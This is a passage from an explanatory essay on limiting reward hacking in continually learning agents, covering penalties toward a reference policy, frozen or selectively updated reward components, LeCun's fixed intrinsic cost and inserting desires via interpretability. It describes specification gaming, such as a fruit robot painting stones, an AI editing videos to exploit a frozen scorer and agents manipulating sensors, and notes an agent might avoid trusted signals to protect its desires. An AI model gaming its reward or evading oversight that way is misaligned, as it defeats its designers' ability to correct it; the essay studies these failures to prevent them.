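If predicted and true reward have a correlation of $\rho$ under the reference policy, the paper sets $\lambda$ to $\sigma\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the predicted reward, so a more reliable reward model gets a weaker penalty. The paper also proves a lower bound on the improvement in true reward over the reference policy. If this bound is positive, the optimised policy is certain to beat the reference, but there may be no policy for which it is positive.

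The table shows the true reward that agents achieved in four simulated tasks, with the scores for traffic and glucose in thousands.

| | Reference policy | No penalty | KL on actions | $\chi^2$ on occupancy | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic response | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose control | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
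| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Without a penalty, every agent did much worse than the reference. The occupancy penalty beat the KL penalty in all four tasks, and for glucose control it recovered most of what was possible. For a chatbot that gives a single answer, the two kinds of penalty are the same, and $\chi^2$ beat KL only slightly (16.94 against 16.81).

These conditions are favourable, because the researchers tried several penalty strengths and the table shows the one that earned the highest true reward, which a deployed agent couldn't observe. In these four tasks, the errors were flaws in a hand-written reward, so exploiting them was specification gaming, but the theorem requires only a correlation, so it also applies to a learned reward model.

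In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) derive a similar penalty by having the agent maximise its reward under the worst reward function that has the assumed correlation with the predicted one. They report better worst-case results than the occupancy method in five environments. But in situations that the reference policy never visits, the correlation places no limit on how bad the true reward could be. The guarantees in both papers cover only policies that stay within the situations the reference policy visits.

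### How the reference gets old

That restriction becomes a bigger problem the longer an agent keeps learning. A reference policy from before the robot owned paint never visits a painted stone or a better fruit-picking tool. Both penalties are infinite for anything with a reference probability of zero, so the robot can't use even a good new option.

The reference can also change unintentionally. If it is a network that reads the agent's evolving representation, its behaviour will shift as that representation changes, as happened to the frozen policy in Nijjer's experiment. Designers can avoid this by giving the reference its own frozen encoder, or by storing its behaviour as raw observations and actions. They would also have to remeasure the correlation between predicted and true reward after each refit, which requires new reward readings.

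One solution is to periodically replace the reference with the agent's current policy, but each penalty then limits only the latest change. With $\lambda = 1$, each round of optimisation multiplies the robot's odds of painting a stone by $e^{1.5}$, or about 4.5. Starting from 0.1%, the robot paints 64% of the time after five rounds and 99.97% after ten. Ten rounds therefore have the same effect as a single round with $\lambda = 0.1$. Updating the reference is safe only if the agent receives reward readings from the new behaviour before that behaviour becomes the standard. If the robot observed the reward for a painted stone in the first round or two, it could correct its prediction while painting was still rare.

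*Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) found that training a reasoning model more conservatively on stored data can increase reward hacking when the model later adapts online. This contradicts the usual assumption that a model that starts closer to its reference will be safer afterwards.

### Can a cautious agent still be useful?

Byrnes argues in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* that penalties of this kind don't address the problem that worries him. He expects advanced AIs to invent and carry out unconventional strategies, and thinks they must do so to compete with unrestrained dangerous AIs. He therefore rules out any method that keeps behaviour within familiar limits. He also objects that these methods restrain what an agent does, not what it wants. For example, he wants to visit Paris but never has, so a penalty on his past behaviour would not have revealed or changed that desire.

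One reply is that the agent can be more cautious when the stakes are higher. The robot loses at most one fruit by painting one stone, and if the most optimistic model were right, each painted stone would be worth 4.5. It therefore makes sense to paint one, observe the reward of 0 and go back to picking fruit. The same evidence wouldn't justify cutting down the orchard to make room for a paint workshop. An agent could use a small $k$ for reversible actions that risk little and a large one for actions that it can't undo, and ask for approval when it's still unclear whether to act even with the large $k$. This would let it find new strategies through small trials instead of limiting it to old ones.

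This caution works only if the agent judges the stakes correctly. That may be easier than judging the reward, because the agent can predict whether an action is reversible mostly from its world model, which gets new data at every step. But to judge how bad an irreversible change would be, the agent needs its reward model, which may be unreliable. It would therefore have to treat large irreversible changes as dangerous by default, including some that would do a lot of good.

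The reply works well for a fruit robot or a coding assistant, where most new ideas can be tried with little at stake. It is weaker in the case Byrnes has in mind, where stopping a dangerous AI may require a large, unfamiliar and irreversible action with no time to ask anyone. A rule based on the stakes would hold the agent back most in that case. Designers could reserve such decisions for people, but Byrnes doubts that an AI that has to wait for human approval could keep up with one that doesn't.

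## Should parts of the reward system be fixed, or updated only at certain times?

Besides using penalties and questions to restrain how an agent acts on its desires, designers could control when those desires may change. An agent that keeps learning updates its world model, and it also updates what it wants through its reward model and value function. Byrnes thinks developers can't switch off updates to the world model, because an agent that stops learning how the world works can't do much of importance. They might be able to switch off updates to what the agent wants, at least some of the time.

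### Too much updating or too little

Byrnes described a dilemma in 2025. If updates continue, the agent's desires match the reward function more and more closely, including its flaws. If updates stop, the desires still depend on concepts that keep changing as the world model learns.

So far, the fruit robot's reward function has matched what its designers wanted. Suppose instead that a camera over the basket gives a reward of 1 for anything red, although the designers want ripe fruit. Effort subtracts 0.3 from the reward for picking a fruit and 0.1 from the reward for painting a grey stone red. A robot with weights of (1, 0) on ripeness and redness predicts a reward of 0 for a painted stone, so it picks ripe red fruit for a net reward of 0.7. Then a red stone falls into the basket by accident and earns a reward of 1. The only weights that fit both this reward and those for ripe red fruit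 are (0, 1). With these weights, the reward model predicts the camera's rewards perfectly, so the robot expects a net reward of 0.9 from each painted stone and fills the basket with stones instead of fruit.

If designers had stopped the updates before that accident, the robot would have kept valuing ripeness. But once it came to distinguish "ripe" from "looks ripe", it could not have learned from reward which to value. Its desires would also have depended on when the updates stopped. Byrnes calls this path dependence and considers it the lesser problem. It still makes an agent harder to predict, because what the agent ends up wanting can depend on the order of its experiences or even on a random seed. With continued updating, designers can at least study the reward function and work out some of the strategies it would favour.

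Stopping training early is a standard remedy for overfitting, in which a model learns the noise in its data. It works when the true pattern is simpler than the noise and the model therefore learns it first. But stopping early doesn't help if the agent learns a flawed desire first, as Byrnes expects with "don't get caught being misleading". He is therefore more interested in stopping particular updates in particular situations.

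In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes writes that continued updating and stopped updating both seem unacceptable to him. He kept rejecting one approach because of the first, then its replacement because of the second. He now sees the dilemma as a fact of life that human societies would face even without AI. If he has to choose, he leans mostly towards continued updating, as in people, and would rely on the AI's own foresight to preserve the values that matter to it. He also hopes to postpone the problem by having an AI work on safety before anyone deploys radical new technology, but he thinks this would only partly help, because philosophical reasoning alone could severely change the AI's concepts.

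### A fixed rule over learned quantities

Byrnes's *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* describes a reward system with two layers. Instead of learning a single score for each plan, the agent learns perhaps dozens of predictors, each of which estimates a named quantity, such as how much food or pain the plan will bring. A simple fixed function then combines the estimates. One version is

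$$\hat r(s, b) = \sum_i m_i(b)\, \hat a_i(s),$$

where $\hat a_i(s)$ is the predicted amount of quantity $i$ in situation $s$, and $m_i(b)$ is a fixed weight that depends on the state of the body, $b$. Experience trains the predictors but never changes the rule for the weights. Byrnes thinks that the brain works roughly like this, with the hypothalamus and brainstem computing the fixed function. Asterisk endorses his broader division of the brain into a part that learns and a mostly hardwired part that steers the learning.

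An experiment on rats shows what such a system could do. Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, taught rats that when a metal lever came out of the wall and a sound played, a tube would put salt solution into their mouths. The rats found the solution, which was about three times as salty as seawater, disgusting, and they learned to turn away from the lever and retreat. A lever on the opposite wall predicted sugar water, which they liked, and a third lever predicted nothing.

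After at least 50 pairings, Robinson and Berridge injected the rats with drugs that imitate a severe salt deficiency, which the rats had never experienced. The next day, the researchers presented the levers without delivering any salt or sugar. The first time the salt lever appeared, the rats approached it, sniffed it and nibbled it. They pressed it over 1,000% more than on any earlier day, although they had always found the salt solution disgusting. Their behaviour towards the other two levers didn't change, so the drugs had not made every lever attractive.

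Later that day, the lever did bring salt, but the rats were no more attracted to it than before. Once their salt levels had recovered, the rats were less attracted to the lever, even though they had not tasted the strong solution since.

A single learned value would have changed more slowly. Suppose the lever starts at −1 and salt is now worth +1. With a learning rate of 0.1, the value after $n$ tastes is $1 - 2 \times 0.9^n$, which becomes positive only at the seventh taste. In the two-layer system, the learned prediction that salt is coming stays the same, but the fixed weight on salt changes from −1 to +1, so the lever becomes attractive immediately. A reward model could also take the body's state as an input, but the rats had no rewards from the new state with which to train it. (Robinson and Berridge caution that the sugar lever may have helped the rats learn that a lever can be attractive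 in the first place.)

Researchers have reproduced this kind of behaviour in simulations. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (2009) describes a model that revalues a learned cue to match the current bodily state, without any new taste of salt. *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning* (2020) does something similar with a model of the basal ganglia, a group of brain structures involved in choosing actions. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* (2023) gives an otherwise conventional reinforcement-learning agent a drive function, which measures how far the body is from its ideal state.

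In a simple version of such an agent, the drive is the squared distance from the ideal salt level, and the reward is how much the drive falls. If the agent is two units short, one unit of salt reduces the drive from 4 to 1 and gives a reward of 3. If it already has the ideal amount, the same unit raises the drive from 0 to 1 and gives a reward of −1. The agent doesn't need to learn this difference by trial and error.

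The two-layer design therefore prevents the agent from misjudging how a change in needs affects the value of something familiar. It can also make rewards less ambiguous, because each predictor may have its own source of data. The fruit robot could use a sugar sensor to measure how ripe every fruit was, even if people rated only a few. Designers can see which quantities count towards a plan's score and change a weight to redirect the agent at once. Byrnes compares this to a car's steering wheel, which has to turn the wheels immediately.

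Fixing the weight on predicted ripeness won't stop the fruit robot from painting stones if its ripeness predictor actually tracks colour. The weights also can't reward a quantity that no predictor estimates, and Byrnes says he has no particularly good plan for choosing the quantities. The salt simulations don't test how accurate the predictors would stay in an agent that keeps forming new concepts.

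### Combining a prediction with a sensor

Textbook reinforcement learning separates the reward, which comes entirely from outside the agent's beliefs, from the predicted reward, which depends entirely on them. Byrnes's salty cracker example combines both sources, because the agent learns to forecast the salt but its body measures the need for salt directly. He calls this a partially grounded reward.

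He suggests it as a compromise for advanced AI. Such an agent would presumably need many reward signals a second to guide its thinking, far more than people could supply. A purely learned reward could supply them, but it would be only as reliable as the model that produces it.

Suppose an agent's reward for a thought is $n\hat a$, where $n$ is the need for salt, which a sensor measures on a scale from 0 to 1, and $\hat a$ is the predicted amount of salt. An error of $e$ in the prediction then changes the reward by $ne$. If drift in the representation makes the agent predict 0.6 units of salt from a piece of chalk, which contains none, the thought of eating the chalk receives a false reward of 0.48 when the need is 0.8, but only 0.06 when the need is 0.1.

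The sensor limits when the error matters, and drift can't alter the sensor's reading because the reading doesn't pass through the learned representation. If the agent eats the chalk and its measured salt level doesn't rise, it has evidence that the prediction was wrong, but the sensor can't prevent the false prediction before then.

This protection works only for quantities that a sensor can measure, such as salt in the blood or charge in a battery. No sensor measures whether a plan is good for people. An agent may also find ways to manipulate the sensor, which would be specification gaming. The salt models are again the closest tests, because they treat the body's need as a separate input.

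### LeCun's fixed cost and trainable critic

In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, LeCun (2022) proposed an agent that plans by minimising a cost. Designers build in one part, the intrinsic cost, and learning never changes it. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* lists damage to the agent and violations of built-in behavioural constraints as examples of intrinsic costs. The rest of the cost comes from a trainable critic, which predicts future intrinsic costs. The intrinsic cost is a reward function with its sign reversed, and the critic acts as a value function.

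LeCun's slides from a 2022 talk show the planner adding up the cost of each imagined state $s_t$:

$$\sum_t C(s_t), \qquad C(s) = \text{intrinsic cost}(s) + \text{trainable cost}(s).$$

The agent can therefore apply its fixed cost function to situations that haven't happened. The agents that Byrnes and Millidge describe can't do this with their reward functions. In principle, this ability removes the need to learn a separate model of immediate reward. The agent can still misjudge a plan if its world model predicts the wrong state or its critic predicts the wrong future cost.

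However, the function can evaluate an imagined state only if its input is the same representation the agent uses to imagine. A commenter on the proposal asked how the module could be immutable when unsupervised learning keeps changing its inputs. Freezing the encoder, or giving the function raw sensor data instead, would have the same drawbacks here as with any frozen reward predictor.

Byrnes's main objection is about what designers would put in the fixed part. Damage is fairly easy to detect, but LeCun also wants the agent to care about people, and nobody knows how to code that. Byrnes imagines an attempt in which people score video frames for signs such as whether the humans in them look happy, and developers train a network on the scores and freeze it inside the intrinsic cost.

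If the learned network were frozen, it would become the reward function, and its generalisation errors would be permanent. Byrnes describes an AI that edits its own videos and finds that certain strange textures make them extremely pleasing to watch, because the network gives them absurdly high scores. Further learning would only make the critic better at predicting those scores. The critic would also make generalisation errors when judging unfamiliar plans, so a search could exploit errors in both the network and the critic.

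LeCun's paper proposes an architecture but doesn't test the complete agent experimentally. Orsula and colleagues' work with damaged space robots gives some indirect evidence about the architecture's weak point, because the robots' frozen reward predictor read a memory that kept changing and their performance declined. But that predictor was learned, so the result is weak evidence about hard-wired costs such as damage.

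### Learning only when a trusted signal is present

A learned predictor can keep influencing an agent while the predictor's own learning is switched off. Byrnes thinks human compassion depends on this. In his account, people have innate detectors for faces, voices and certain kinds of touch. When these detect someone, another part of the brain learns to recognise the thought of a person. That part's learning rate drops to zero when nobody is present, but it continues to respond to thoughts. The idea of an absent friend's suffering can therefore produce a real negative reward.

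The correction rule needs only one extra factor:

$$\hat y \leftarrow \hat y + \alpha\, g\,(y - \hat y),$$

where $\hat y$ is the prediction, $y$ is the trusted signal, and $g$ is 1 when that signal is available and 0 otherwise. Suppose someone thinks of an absent friend 20 times and the learning rate is 0.1. If the brain treated the missing face as a signal of 0 each time, the response would fall to about 12% of its original strength. With $g = 0$, it stays the same.

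In a simpler example from Byrnes, an animal sees a large spider and closes its eyes. Its innate detector no longer signals danger, but the spider is still there. An animal that treated the missing signal as evidence of safety would learn to deal with spiders by closing its eyes. This is the same mistake as recording a reward of 0 when nobody scored the result.

Selective updating prevents this false correction but preserves any error in situations where the trusted signal never appears. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* raises the concern that an AI might spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears, or be indifferent to humans. Drift can also accumulate between corrections, and a capable agent might avoid the trusted signal to protect its current desires.

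In July 2026, Byrnes added that he had overstated the connection between paused updates and kindness. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* explains that pausing updates on its own produces things like phobias and risk aversion. Kindness requires the reward function to respond to the right thing, such as the agent's belief that someone else is happy. He also debates whether kindness needs occasional contact with people who could catch the agent misbehaving, since people with unchecked power often behave badly. He concludes that it may be possible to build motivations that survive an extreme imbalance of power, but that they wouldn't arise automatically.

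Mohammedalamen and Bowling's plant-watering robot is a simple test of the update rule, though not of compassion. Its reward model learned only from steps with a reward reading and predicted the reward on the rest. The robot did well where those predictions were right, but it also watered cacti where it never got a reading. Pausing the updates preserves the model's incorrect generalisations as well as its correct ones.

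### Inserting a desire directly

Designers might avoid learning from reward altogether by finding a suitable concept inside the agent and making the agent value it. John Wentworth proposed a version of this in 2022, and Byrnes proposed another in 2023, in which developers make an agent value "human flourishing" and then limit later updates. The agent first learns about the world, partly from human language. Developers then use interpretability tools, which examine a network's internal workings, to find the activity that represents the concept.

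In a simple model, the value of a thought is the sum of the values of the concepts in it. Suppose developers set "human flourishing" to 10 and everything else to 0. Recharging the agent's battery then has no value in itself, but the thought of recharging so that it can help people flourish has a value of 10. Reasoning out every such connection would be slow, so Byrnes expects a practical agent to give some value to useful steps like recharging. This means some updates have to continue. He hopes the useful steps would stay less valuable than the original goal, but he isn't sure.

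The developers also have to find the right concept. They could record which parts of the network become active when someone in a video says "human flourishing", but those parts might represent a person saying the words rather than flourishing itself. Byrnes suggests checking what else activates them and how they connect to other concepts. A concept such as "I am being helpful" would be harder to find, because the AI would have to be sincerely helpful while the developers recorded its activity, and it might behave the same way if it were pretending.

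If the plan worked, the agent would have no flawed reward function to fit more and more closely. Byrnes also argues that the agent wouldn't deliberately deceive itself into believing that people were flourishing, because it would judge self-deception by its present desire for them to flourish. But the edit would preserve any mistake made in identifying the concept, and limiting later updates would make that mistake harder to correct.

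In 2023, Byrnes thought the plan could plausibly lead to a future better than the present, though he had no strong reason to expect this. He has since become more pessimistic, mainly because the meaning of a fuzzy concept can change as the agent learns, even if the value assigned to it stays fixed. He now says he has ideas for installing simple or concrete goals, and goals related to people's feelings, but not a complicated goal such as what people would want if they knew more.

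He still leans towards a narrower use of interpretability. Developers could label an AI's concepts of human emotions, and the reward function could respond when the AI thinks a person is happy or suffering. The AI would keep learning about people, so the developers would again have to decide whether to update the labels.

Byrnes's plan is for a kind of AI that doesn't yet exist. Wu and Tang found stable concepts in language models, which suggests that an inserted desire might survive a short period of training. But they didn't edit any desires, and Byrnes is mainly concerned with years of learning.

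### Can culture and reasoning do this work?

A commenter on Byrnes's 2025 post thinks he puts too much weight on innate rewards, and argues that much of the morality relevant to AI comes from culture. People learn it through their world models, extend it by reasoning, and eventually come to feel it. One example is utilitarian concern for all suffering, an intuition the commenter thinks hardly anyone had before the 18th century. For most of history, innate compassion also did little to stop people from accepting slavery, even when they saw its effects every day. The commenter would therefore try to distil the best moral ideas in human culture into an AI's value function.

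Byrnes replies that people absorb culture because innate drives make them want to, and that they particularly copy those they admire. He thinks every moral movement appeals to some innate motive, such as compassion, spite or a desire for justice. No movement campaigns for trees to have an even number of leaves. He accepts that the benefits of cooperation help explain human cultures, but doubts that those benefits would make an indifferent AI start to care about people.

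Another commenter suggests raising an AI as people raise children, with the reward function as only a starting point. Byrnes agrees that the training environment matters and designers should plan it together with the reward function. But learned associations usually fade when the environment no longer supports them, and an AI that keeps learning will eventually enter the real world, which its designers can't control the way they control a training environment. He also thinks that no upbringing could make up for a bad enough reward function.

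The case for relying on culture is strongest for language models, which learn human moral concepts from text before reinforcement learning begins. This knowledge can resolve some ambiguities without another reward reading. A fruit robot that has read about orchards could infer that people want fruit they can eat, and so value "ripe" instead of "looks ripe". But it can act on that inference only if its designers let its reasoning change what it values. Freezing its desires to prevent specification gaming would also block this correction, while leaving them open to change would mean depending on the quality of the robot's reasoning.
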